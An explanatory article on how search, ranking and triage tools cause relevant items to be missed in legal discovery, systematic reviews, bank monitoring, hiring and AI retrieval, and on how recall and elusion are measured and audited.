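# How ranking, search and triage tools keep relevant items from human reviewers, and how to audit what they exclude

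## What a prioritising tool does and what a miss is

A prioritising tool is software that searches, filters, scores or orders items and so determines which of them a person reads, and when. Organisations use these tools when they receive more documents, scans, reports or alerts than staff can open. Lawyers use them to find the emails that a client must hand over to the other side in a lawsuit. Research teams use them for systematic reviews, which try to cover every study on a question. Hospitals use them to prioritise scans, online platforms to prioritise user reports, employers to sort job applications, and banks to rank transactions that might be money laundering.

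A relevant item is one that the reviewer would act on or count if they read it properly. Relevant items tend to be rare. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a paper on a screening tool for systematic reviews, cites an analysis of 195 such reviews in which the searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records each, and on average 2.94% of the records belonged in the review. A miss is a relevant item that, because of the tool, nobody reads or somebody reads too late for it to matter.

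### The path of one item

An email relevant to a lawsuit has to pass through several stages before a person opens and judges it. First, someone has to collect it, which means choosing whose mailboxes to copy, from which dates and in which file types. Lawyers then apply a search or filter, often a list of keywords, and exclude every document that contains none of them. Next, a model scores each remaining document by how likely it is to be relevant, based on documents that reviewers have already labelled. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review. Reviewers then either read only the documents above a cut-off score or rank, or work through a queue from the top for as long as they have time.

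The email can go unseen in three ways. It may never enter the tool, because nobody copied the mailbox it was in. The tool may exclude it, through the filter or the cut-off, and so put it in the excluded set. This set is all the items that the tool left unread by any person (lawyers call it the "null set" or "discard pile"). Or the email may stay in the queue but rank so low that a reviewer gets to it after the deadline, or never. Each case calls for a different search. An excluded email is still in the system, so an auditor can draw a sample that might contain it. No such sample can contain an email that nobody collected. A low-ranked email will look like pending work rather than a rejection.

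A reviewer may also open the email and wrongly mark it irrelevant. This excludes the email too, but it is a human error rather than a miss in the sense above.

### Four measures and an example

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are relevant. Guided by a tool, people read 10,000 items and find 800 relevant ones. The other 200 relevant items lie among the 90,000 that nobody reads. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the readers recognise every relevant item they open.) Every item falls into one of four cells:

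| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by a person | 800 (found) | 9,200 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
| Left unread | 200 (misses) | 89,800 (rightly left out) | 90,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- Recall, the share of all relevant items that reached a reviewer: found ÷ (found + misses) = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%. Medicine calls this sensitivity.
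- Precision, the share of the items shown to the reviewer that are relevant: found ÷ (found + false alarms) = 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8%.
- Prevalence, the share of all items that are relevant: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1%.
- Elusion, the share of the excluded set that is relevant: misses ÷ (misses + rightly left out) = 200 ÷ 90,000 = 0.22%.

Recall and elusion describe the same 200 items here and leave very different impressions. A fifth of the relevant material is missing, and yet only one unread item in 450 is relevant. The two figures are tied together by a simple identity:

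elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall) ÷ share of items left unread

In the example that is 0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22%. When relevant items are rare, elusion is therefore low whatever the tool does. Even if nobody read anything, elusion would be only 1%. If the collection had held 250 relevant items, of which people found 50 and missed 200, elusion would again be 0.22%, but recall would be only 20%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a tool that excluded all 100,000 items would classify 99% of them correctly.

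Tools with the same recall can also differ in precision. *CARF* (2026), a paper on training language models to screen studies for systematic reviews, compares models on a set with 166 eligible studies. Two of them reached the same recall, about 96%, but one raised 119 false alarms and the other 325. A team using the second model would have had to read 206 more irrelevant studies without finding any more eligible ones.

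A recall figure also depends on which stages of the review it covers. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack (2020) separate the recall of the keyword filter, the ranking and the human reviewer. End-to-end recall, the share of relevant documents that survive all three stages, is the product of the three figures. If each stage keeps 85% of relevant documents, the whole process keeps 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61%. If each keeps 70%, the process keeps 34%. Dropping the keyword filter in the 85% case raises end-to-end recall to 72%, which is why Grossman and Cormack advise against filtering by keyword before ranking, cost aside. The multiplication is exact only when each stage's recall is measured on the relevant documents that passed the previous stage.

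People confuse recall for one stage of a review with recall for the whole review. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe a lawsuit, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, in which one side promised at least 75% recall and later reported 81%. The 81% covered only the software's selection of documents. Lawyers then read those documents and passed on the ones they judged relevant. With the lawyers' own recall at around 70%, end-to-end recall comes to about 57%.

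The same thing happens in research screening, where reviewers usually judge abstracts first and fetch the full text only of the studies that pass. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a test of one language model in three arrangements. Recall was 0.81 when the model screened abstracts and then full texts, and 0.92 when people screened the abstracts and the model read only the full texts. Skipping the abstract stage and giving the model every full text produced a recall of 0.89, but raised the cost of converting the papers into machine-readable text from about $37 to $303. So a good part of the loss came from the abstract stage, and avoiding it required either human labour or more money.

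### False alarms are visible and misses are not

In the running example, the reviewers see all 9,200 false alarms but none of the 200 misses. Each false alarm takes some of their time and leaves an entry in the log.

Suppose a manager's records show that reviewers read 10,000 items, found 800 relevant, and left 90,000 unread. Precision is 8%, but recall is almost entirely unknown because its denominator includes the misses, which could number anywhere from 0 to 90,000. The same records are therefore consistent with recall of 100% or below 1%. The rate at which relevant items turn up near the end of a ranked queue offers a hint, but only about items that resemble those the model has already ranked well. Someone has to examine the excluded set or bring in evidence from elsewhere to get a firmer estimate.

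Grossman and Cormack warn that people often take high precision as a sign of high recall. This happened in the 1985 STAIRS experiment, where lawyers believed they had found three-quarters of the relevant documents but had found only a fifth.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a miss. In a systematic review, a false alarm adds a little extra reading, because a reviewer will discard the study at the full-text stage. A wrongly excluded study is typically not recovered, as *CARF* notes, since the later stages include only studies that passed the earlier ones.

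Adding more screeners helps, but eligible records that all of them reject still go unseen. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by large language models, on 316 records that the researchers had confirmed as eligible. Only 84 were kept in all nine sets. Seven were kept in just one set, in each case a human one. But the researchers could confirm eligibility only for records that at least one of their screening workflows had kept, so the 316 leave out any eligible records that every workflow rejected. The comparison gives no way to estimate how many there were.

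### The comparison with unaided review

The tools can still be worth using despite their misses. At a minute per item, one person would need about 1,670 hours to review the 100,000 items in the example, and many real collections are much larger. Without a tool, a team with time for 10,000 items that picked them at random would expect to find 100 relevant ones and leave 900 unread, so 200 misses is a good result by comparison.

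A team that read everything would have no misses in the strict sense, but it would still lose items because people overlook things. *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)* (2026), a review of research on human–robot interaction, used small language models to recheck titles and abstracts that a person had screened once. The recheck found 39 relevant papers that the person had overlooked. A fair assessment of a tool therefore compares its losses with what the same reviewers would lose without it. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the relevant items they open. In the running example, they would find 560 with the tool and 700 by reading everything, which takes ten times the effort. Reading everything gives higher recall here, unless reading ten times as much makes reviewers worse at recognising relevant items.

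*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared software-assisted review with manual review, and courts in several countries later relied on the comparison when they approved these methods. It used data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. For five mock legal requests, two teams (the firm H5 and the University of Waterloo) used software to choose what to read, and on average read 1.9% of the collection. Law students and professional reviewers manually coded a sample, which the study used to estimate how they would have performed on the whole collection. A senior lawyer settled the disputed documents, and those rulings helped form the reference standard, the relevance judgements treated as correct.

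The assisted reviews averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for the manual reviews. The difference in precision was highly statistically significant. The difference in recall was not significant, and the manual reviewers had higher recall on two of the five requests. The data suggest that assisted review achieved roughly the same recall as manual review with a fiftieth of the reading.

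The study also examined 211 documents that the manual reviewers had overlooked, and found that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% were open to debate. A professional reviewer had marked one of the overlooked documents, a short email whose writer says he will be shredding until 11am, as irrelevant to a request about the destruction of documents. Grossman and Cormack attribute such errors to causes such as fatigue and inattention. They suspect that the manual reviewers would have done worse on the full collection, where relevant documents were scarcer than in the sample.

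The result calls for caution because Cormack led the Waterloo team, and because the two teams were the most consistently effective of the eleven that took part. Fifteen of the 24 assisted reviews in that year's exercise scored poorly on a combined measure of recall and precision. The result shows what some tools can do when experts use them, but it doesn't establish how well tools work in general.

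Later work has mostly agreed on recall. Grossman and Cormack describe a test on 401,960 emails from the office of a Virginia governor, which a senior state archivist had already reviewed by hand. His recall ranged from 89% to 97% across three categories, and the tool's from 90% to 96%. Both ranges are unusually high, probably because the tool was trained on the archivist's decisions and his later decisions served as the reference standard.

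In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP compared a generative AI tool with a conventional ranked review on some 45,000 documents from a public opioid archive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, that the generative tool reached 88% recall with 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the conventional review reached 64% with a team of 24 who spent 1,123 hours.

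Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that the two percentages cover different stretches of the path. The 64% counts only documents that the ranking put forward and that contract lawyers then also marked relevant. The 88% has no such human step. With the lawyers' decisions applied to both, the generative tool gets 59.5% and the ranked review 64%. With them removed from both, it is 88% against 97.2%. (They hold a patent on a rival method that does well in the same paper, though the like-for-like point does not depend on it.)

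An expert had identified about 73 relevant documents in a random sample. The ranking sent about 71 of these to the contract lawyers, who recognised about 47. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the lawyers' reading rather than the ranking, although the ranking sent them three-quarters of the collection and so saved them little work. The team's routine check, which sampled the documents set aside, had estimated recall at 100%. As Cameron explains, that check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had opened and wrongly rejected.

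"Wrongly" here means in the view of one expert. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents he accepted, and he rejected 61% of those they accepted. When the researchers showed him the generative tool's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten of them. Cormack and Grossman point out that competent reviewers normally disagree this much, so a recall figure such as 64% or 88% always depends on who judged relevance. Two such figures are comparable only when they are based on the same judgement.

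## Items lost before ranking

A model can score a document only after someone loads it into the tool and a filter or search lets it through. Relevant items drop out at both steps, and a test of the ranking model alone doesn't count them.

### Items that never enter the tool

The simplest way to lose relevant items is to never connect their source to the tool. A company might collect email for a lawsuit but leave out the chat service where staff discussed the matter, or a hospital's triage software might receive scans from the main site but not from a satellite clinic. Date limits have the same effect. If collection starts in January 2020, the tool never receives a relevant memo from December 2019.

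Other items are lost because the software can't read their content. A text search can match the words in a scanned letter only after character recognition has turned the image into text. If the letter is handwritten or a faint photocopy, recognition may produce gibberish or nothing, and then no query will find it. Much the same happens with password-protected files, incomplete uploads, audio recordings, and documents in a language the software can't process. Software often skips such files and adds a line to an error log.

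An organisation can catch some of these losses by comparing the number of files at the source with the number in the tool, and by listing the files for which the tool holds little or no text. Neither check finds files from a source that nobody thought to include.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, shows how large such a gap can become. Like other big banks, it used software to check transactions against rules, called scenarios, that describe patterns typical of money laundering. A match produces an alert, which analysts review, and they report suspicious cases to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Transactions that trigger no alert get no such review.

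In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over its failures to control money laundering. The bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. Plea Agreement* (2024) that its system monitored only about 8% of transaction volume. The bank had excluded all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (the US network for transfers such as wages and bills), most cheques, and many other types of transaction. The unmonitored activity came to about $18.3 trillion between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024.

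No scenario, however well designed, could raise an alert on that money. If criminal funds had been spread evenly across the bank's transactions, a perfect set of scenarios would have had a recall of 8%. The funds probably weren't spread evenly, and the true recall is unknown.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The missing transaction types do not explain the whole sum. The largest network deposited cash over the counter, sometimes more than a million dollars in a day, and its organiser bribed employees with gift cards. Five employees helped another network by opening accounts and supplying cash cards. The Department of Justice blames the bank's whole programme, including its staff training and inaccurate reports of large cash transactions.

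In the third case, a group posing as jewellery wholesalers used at least five shell companies whose accounts shared the same signatories. The bank filed its first suspicious activity report on them in April 2022, after law enforcement alerted it. By then the accounts had been open for over 13 months and had moved nearly $120 million.

The bank had repeated warnings that its monitoring was weak. In 2013 a regulator told it to write procedures for developing new scenarios as risks changed, but in 2020 its internal auditors found that it still had no procedure for introducing them. The auditors had also found, in 2018, that the scenarios for high-risk countries relied on an outdated list, so the system had gaps even within the 8%. In 2019 a consultant reported that outdated settings were generating so many alerts that staff struggled to focus on high-risk customers. Meanwhile, executives held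 budgets flat from year to year. The Justice Department's case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, describes the exclusion of transaction types as intentional and notes that the bank added no new scenarios from 2014 through 2022.

Better scenarios would have fixed only part of this. Testing scenarios on the data that the system receives can't show whether there was suspicious activity in the other 92%. To find what the system missed, the bank has to search its own payment records. FinCEN announced that TD Bank agreed to have an independent consultant analyse its historical transactions so that the bank can file the missing reports. This is possible only because the bank kept records of payments that its monitoring system never checked. An organisation can't go back and review a document that it never collected or has since deleted.

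### Knock-out filters in hiring

A filter can also remove items that entered the tool intact. Recruitment software commonly lets an employer set knock-out criteria, such as a degree, a licence or a minimum number of years in a similar job. If an applicant fails one of them, the software removes the application before a recruiter or a scoring model compares it with any others.

*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman, Sage-Gavin and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 2,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. 88% of the employers agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for jobs requiring mid-level skills. Nearly half of the companies filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months, which can result from illness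 or caring for a child and may have little bearing on whether the person can do the job.

These are employers' opinions of their own filters. The survey did not reassess a sample of rejected applications, so it provides no recall figure. But the opinions are plausible, because criteria that each look mild to the person setting them can together exclude many suitable applicants. Suppose an employer sets five criteria, and each one alone lets through 90% of the people who could do the job well. If the criteria are independent, only 59% of those people pass all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

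### The STAIRS experiment

Lawyers' keyword searches work in a similar way. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, carefully tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing specified words or combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the construction of the San Francisco area's BART rail system. The parties had settled by the time of the test, but the company had other lawsuits pending and wanted to know how well the system worked.

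The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned the requests into searches and sent copies of the results to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for any number of further searches. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer judged them to contain more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set this standard themselves and considered it essential to the defence.

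The researchers measured 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79% and average recall 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers believed every search had achieved.

Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reported separate figures for vital documents. The lawyers had said they needed all of these, but the searches found 48.2% of them on average. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the later samples found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one in the collection, the average falls to 32.6%.

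The low recall was not clearly the paralegals' fault. A lawyer who repeated five of the searches at the terminal averaged 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals on the same requests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Blair and Maron tested whether seeing mostly relevant documents had led the lawyers to mistake high precision for high recall, and found little support for this. Precision was somewhat higher, at about 85%, in the searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt, but that difference was not significant either. The lawyers also kept searching in several cases where the first results had been very precise. Blair's later explanation was that a search in a large collection nearly always finds a fair amount of useful material, and the searcher cannot judge how much remains.

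### How the researchers estimated what was missing

To calculate recall, the researchers needed to know how many relevant documents the searches had missed. As a control, they drew a random sample from the whole collection, but it contained none of the missed documents because relevant ones were too scarce. A typical request had between 100 and 200 relevant documents among 40,000, or 0.25% to 0.5%, so a random sample of 200 documents would contain at most one on average.

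They therefore looked where missed documents were most likely to be. If a lawyer was satisfied with a search for documents containing all four terms A, B, C and D, the researchers would then search for documents containing A, B and C but *not* D, then A, B and D but *not* C, and so on. A four-term search has 14 such variations with at least one term present and at least one absent. Their results don't overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also widened the searches with synonyms.

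The researchers drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyers didn't know that they were judging samples rather than the results of their own searches. To check consistency, the researchers sent some sets of documents more than once, weeks or months apart, and the lawyers never changed their judgment of whether a document was relevant. The researchers then used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate how many were in the set it came from.

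The result is an upper bound on recall because it leaves out missed documents elsewhere in the collection. Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents, and sampling suggested that the neighbouring sets held 120 more. Estimated recall is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. If another 150 relevant documents lay outside those sets, true recall would be 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. Blair and Maron thought this quite possible and wrote that they might not have found even half of the missed documents. The bound is also subject to sampling error, which Blair puts at about five percentage points either way for their 20% average.

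Some of the loss may have happened before anyone searched. The 1985 article describes STAIRS as a full-text system, but Blair explained a year later that the company had generally loaded only the parts of each document that editors had picked as most significant or representative. The system held a little over 100,000 pages of text to represent 350,000. A search could not match text that the editors had left out. The published figures don't separate this loss from the loss due to the choice of search terms.

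### Why the searches failed

One request concerned an accident at issue in the lawsuit. The paralegals searched for "accident" and several relevant names. Many of the documents they needed instead used the words "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. One set of minutes began with a speaker saying that everyone knew why they were there. Other documents covered only the technical causes or were written before the accident.

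Word choice also depended on the writer. People who were critical of what had happened tended to write "accident", while those who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". The search was therefore more likely to miss documents by the people whose accounts a lawyer would most want to read, and an average recall figure does not show this bias.

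In another case, the researchers traced a piece of equipment through the files. The lawyers knew it as "trap correction". Other documents called it the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", its inventor wrote about the "Roman circle method", and a team testing it in another city called it the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours tracing it and stopped because they ran out of time. For a different request, the original search used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more words and phrases that led to further relevant documents.

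Broader searches would have found more relevant documents, but some single words retrieved over 10,000 documents. The searchers therefore required additional terms to reduce the number, and each added term also excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron explain that a search finds a relevant document only if the searcher uses a term *and* the document contains it. If the chances of these are 0.6 and 0.7 for one term, a search on that term has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of finding the document. If the corresponding chances for a second term are 0.5 and 0.6, requiring both terms reduces the chance to 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%.

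The following table extends the calculation to longer searches, with the same probability for every choice of term and every appearance in a document.

| Required terms | Recall if each probability is 0.7 | Recall if each probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 25% |
| 2 | 24% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Searches with four or five required terms were fairly common in the experiment. The calculation somewhat overstates the loss because it treats the terms as independent, whereas a document that contains one word about a subject is more likely to contain another. It also covers only one search, and the lawyers combined the results of many. Even so, it helps explain how experienced people could search repeatedly and still find only 20% of the relevant documents.

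### Salton's objection and Blair's reply

In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), the computer scientist Gerard Salton accepted the measurements but disputed what they implied. He argued that 20% recall at about 75% precision (the average weighted by the size of each search) was typical of working systems and rather good. Blair and Maron had suggested that manual subject indexing was preferable when recall mattered, but they hadn't tested a manually indexed system, so their data could not support the comparison.

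Salton compared STAIRS with other systems. Medlars, a search service of the US National Library of Medicine, covered over 700,000 documents that specialists had indexed by hand. Narrow Medlars searches had 19% recall at 80% precision, almost exactly the STAIRS result. Broader searches reached 89% recall at 20% precision, and users had to look through only 500 to 600 documents. In a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, an automatic search of titles and abstracts had 78% recall, against 56% for manual indexing. On this view, STAIRS had been operating at the high-precision, low-recall end of a trade-off that every search system faces.

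Blair and Maron published a point-by-point response in *Full-text information retrieval* (1990). Blair's main argument, which he also made in his own papers of 1986 and 1996, was that recall figures from different studies often can't be compared. The denominator includes the relevant documents that the search missed, so an evaluator who doesn't look hard for them will report higher recall. Blair held that the Medlars evaluation had used an unreliable method, citing earlier work by Don Swanson.

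Salton seems right that the experiment doesn't show manual indexing to be better, and that the searchers could have traded precision for recall. It is less clear how far they could have gone. Salton attributed the manageable size of the broad Medlars results to the variety of the collection, which covered all of biomedicine, making unrelated material easy to exclude, whereas every document in the lawsuit had some connection with the case. Blair's point about evaluators is a good reason to distrust the Medlars curve as a benchmark, but it doesn't establish where the true curve lies.

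The dispute has limited bearing on someone relying on a search, because neither side denied that the lawyers needed 75% recall and believed they had it, but had about 20%. IBM claimed that internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

### Search by meaning

Many current systems address the vocabulary problem with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that a model computes from a piece of text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance. When a user enters a query, the system computes an embedding for it and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar.

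Embedding search fixes much of the problem with "accident". A query about an accident will usually score well against a passage about an unfortunate incident, even though they share no important words. Misspellings do less damage, and the searcher no longer has to guess the exact phrase. Embeddings help much less with the "air truck", since a general model is unlikely to connect that phrase with trap correction unless the passage describes the device. Minutes that leave the subject unstated because everyone present knew it remain hard to find for the same reason. Embedding search can also do worse than keyword search on names, part numbers and other strings where the exact characters matter.

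The length of an embedding also sets a mathematical limit on which documents a search can rank at the top together. Suppose each document's embedding is a single number, and the system scores the document by multiplying that number by the query's number. A positive query puts the documents with the largest numbers first, and a negative query puts those with the smallest first. Four documents form six possible pairs, but only two of those pairs can be the top two results, so no query will work for a user who needs one of the other four. Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the size of the collection.

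Weller, Boratko, Naim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this result, which links the embedding length a task requires to a property of the table recording which documents are relevant to which queries. To estimate the limit in practice, they had an optimiser choose the numbers in each embedding directly instead of deriving them from text, which is the most favourable case possible. They extrapolated that embeddings of 1,024 numbers could return every possible pair of documents only in collections of up to about 4 million documents, and embeddings of 4,096 numbers only in collections of up to about 250 million.

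They also built a test in very simple language, using 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each question asks who likes a particular thing, and two profiles are correct. The embedding models they tested found fewer than 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results, while a standard keyword method found over 90%.

The test is deliberately harsh, because its questions cover nearly every possible pairing within a small group of profiles. Ordinary users rarely need such arbitrary combinations. 50,000 documents is also far below the theoretical limit for long embeddings, so the poor scores must be due in large part to how developers train the models. The keyword method did well partly because the profiles, unlike the documents in the STAIRS collection, use the same words as the questions. The two methods miss different items, so there is a good case for running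 both and combining the results.

### Assistants that read a few passages

AI assistants that answer questions about a collection of documents usually begin with a search of this kind. They retrieve a handful of passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The user may never see the search results. If 40 passages bear on a question and the assistant retrieves ten, recall can't exceed 25%, even when all ten are relevant. This may not matter when one passage contains the whole answer, but it matters a great deal for a request such as "list every complaint about this product". An incomplete answer will read as fluently as a complete one.

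More capable assistants search several times and revise their queries as they go. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they still miss, using 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. People had checked which documents contained the evidence for each answer. With a keyword search, OpenAI's GPT-5 retrieved roughly three-fifths of the evidence documents and answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. Switching the same model to an embedding search raised these figures to roughly four-fifths and 70.1%. It still missed about a fifth of the known evidence, after some twenty searches per question. Newer models may well search better, but they can still use only what the search returns.

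### How the losses multiply

Recall multiplies across stages. If a keyword filter keeps 700 of 1,000 relevant items (70%) and the ranking brings 80% of those to a reviewer, reviewers see 560, an end-to-end recall of 56%.

If the team tests its tool by sampling only documents that passed the filter, it measures recall of 80%. That figure is correct for the ranking, but it leaves out the 300 relevant documents that the filter removed, out of 440 missed in total. Overall recall is 56%, and a larger sample from the same documents would only make the 80% more precise. A better model would help only up to a point, since even a perfect ranking would find just 700 of the 1,000 relevant documents.

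End-to-end recall is also multiplied by the share of relevant items that were collected. If nobody had copied one department's files, and the 1,000 relevant items were only 90% of those that existed, end-to-end recall would drop to about 50%.

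## Why relevant items receive low scores

Some relevant items get through collection and filtering, but the ranking model scores them so low that nobody reads them. This mostly depends on which examples the model learned from, what it learned to predict, and how much information each item contains.

### From an item to a score

Most ranking tools start from examples that people have labelled. In *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025), Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues simulated screening with ASReview, a free tool that ranks abstracts. Each simulation began with ten relevant and ten irrelevant abstracts. The tool converted every abstract into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as how often each word occurs. A model then learned which features distinguish relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones, computed the probability that each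 remaining abstract was relevant, and sorted them from highest to lowest. After every ten decisions, it learned from the new labels and sorted the rest again.

Suppose the review is about drugs for high blood pressure. The word "hypertension" appears in eight of the ten relevant examples and two of the irrelevant ones, so it multiplies the odds of relevance by four. "Placebo" appears in six and three, so it doubles them. Starting from even odds, an abstract with both words gets odds of 8 to 1, or a score of 89%. A relevant abstract that contains neither stays at 50%, below every irrelevant abstract that mentions hypertension. (Real models use thousands of features, and some also count the absence of a word.)

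The method works well on average. Compared with reading in random order, the ranking saved 61% to 90% of the reading needed to reach 95% recall in reviews of treatments, and 32% to 60% in reviews of prognosis. Spiero and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of relevant records in the prognosis reviews.

Image software instead uses a neural network that learns its own features from labelled images. Large language models can work without labelled examples, using criteria written in plain language to return a decision or a rating.

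### Kinds of item with few examples

If one kind of document makes up 5% of the relevant items, ten randomly chosen relevant examples have a 60% chance of including none of that kind (0.95¹⁰). The model then gets no evidence from them that the features specific to that kind indicate relevance. Fifty examples would reduce the chance to 8%, but a kind that makes up 1% of the relevant items would still usually be absent or appear only once.

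Having few training examples can also lead to false alarms instead of misses. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) tested software that its developers had trained on 275,399 images. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) had the fewest training examples of any finding. The software detected consolidation in 83% of the images that showed it, but also raised a false alarm on about a third of the images that didn't.

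### Learning close to what reviewers have already found

Many tools that learn during a review show reviewers the highest-scoring items first. This finds relevant items quickly, but most new labels then go to items similar to those already labeled. In a bribery case, for example, the first relevant emails might all discuss consulting invoices. The model ranks other emails about invoices highly, reviewers mark them relevant, and the model gives more weight to features related to invoices. Relevant emails about a free holiday stay near the bottom, where nobody labels them.

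If reviewers keep reading, the low scores only delay the holiday emails. Once the invoice emails run out, a holiday email may surface, and labeling it relevant can raise the scores of the others. If reviewers stop before then, they miss the holiday emails. Tools can reduce this risk by also showing reviewers items with uncertain predictions, or by drawing training items from the whole collection.

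Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis of the opioid documents gives some evidence that the problem need not be severe. They trained one model on a weighted sample of 2,000 documents from across the collection. Both this model and the commercial tool's ranking, which reviewers had worked through in order, eventually reached all 73 documents that the expert had marked relevant. With so few documents, however, a type that made up 1% of the relevant material would have had a 48% chance of not appearing among them.

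### A target that stands in for the real one

A model learns to predict whatever its labels record, and sometimes nobody has recorded what matters. Health systems in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. Databases have no field for "need", so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's health care costs.

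*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score from the algorithm. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, and measured health by diagnoses and signs of uncontrolled illness such as high blood pressure. Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score above which the programme selected patients automatically (the top 3%), they had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

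The cause was unequal access to care. Black patients had annual costs about $1,800 lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

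A lower cut-off would have let in more patients of both groups, but healthier White patients would still have ranked ahead of sicker Black patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers worked with the developer to remedy this by changing the target. In the developer's national data, a target that combined predicted illness with predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

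The detailed findings concern one algorithm at one academic centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. But the underlying error is easy to repeat, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now asks developers whether the outcome their model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. Routine testing has lagged behind, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for checking models already in use.

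Reviewers' decisions are also only a stand-in for relevance, since a tired lawyer can misjudge a document. Random errors do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Cormack and Grossman trained their sample-based model only on the contract lawyers' decisions, yet it agreed with the expert slightly more often than the lawyers did. But the model will learn errors that are consistent, such as every reviewer dismissing a certain type of message.

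### Thin records and the groups they affect

An item can also score low because the tool receives too little information about it. In the chest X-ray test, radiologists who looked at the missed findings often described them as small, subtle or visible only in the side view. The software also shrank each image to 75 by 75 pixels before classifying it. If the image spans 35 cm of the body, a nodule 1 cm across is about two pixels wide. The researchers didn't test whether the shrinking caused any of the misses.

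Published tests can hide this problem because researchers often remove items with little text before testing. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) built the *SESR-Eval* benchmark from 24 software engineering reviews and dropped 5,418 records, 13.6% of the total, because they couldn't obtain the abstracts. A recall figure from this benchmark doesn't cover such records, but a team running a real review still has to decide how to handle them.

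Poor records are often concentrated among particular people. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes and mainly indicate that a person uses a lot of health care. Such a model can work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. The readmission paper cites models of intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks that were less accurate for lower-income and otherwise disadvantaged patients.

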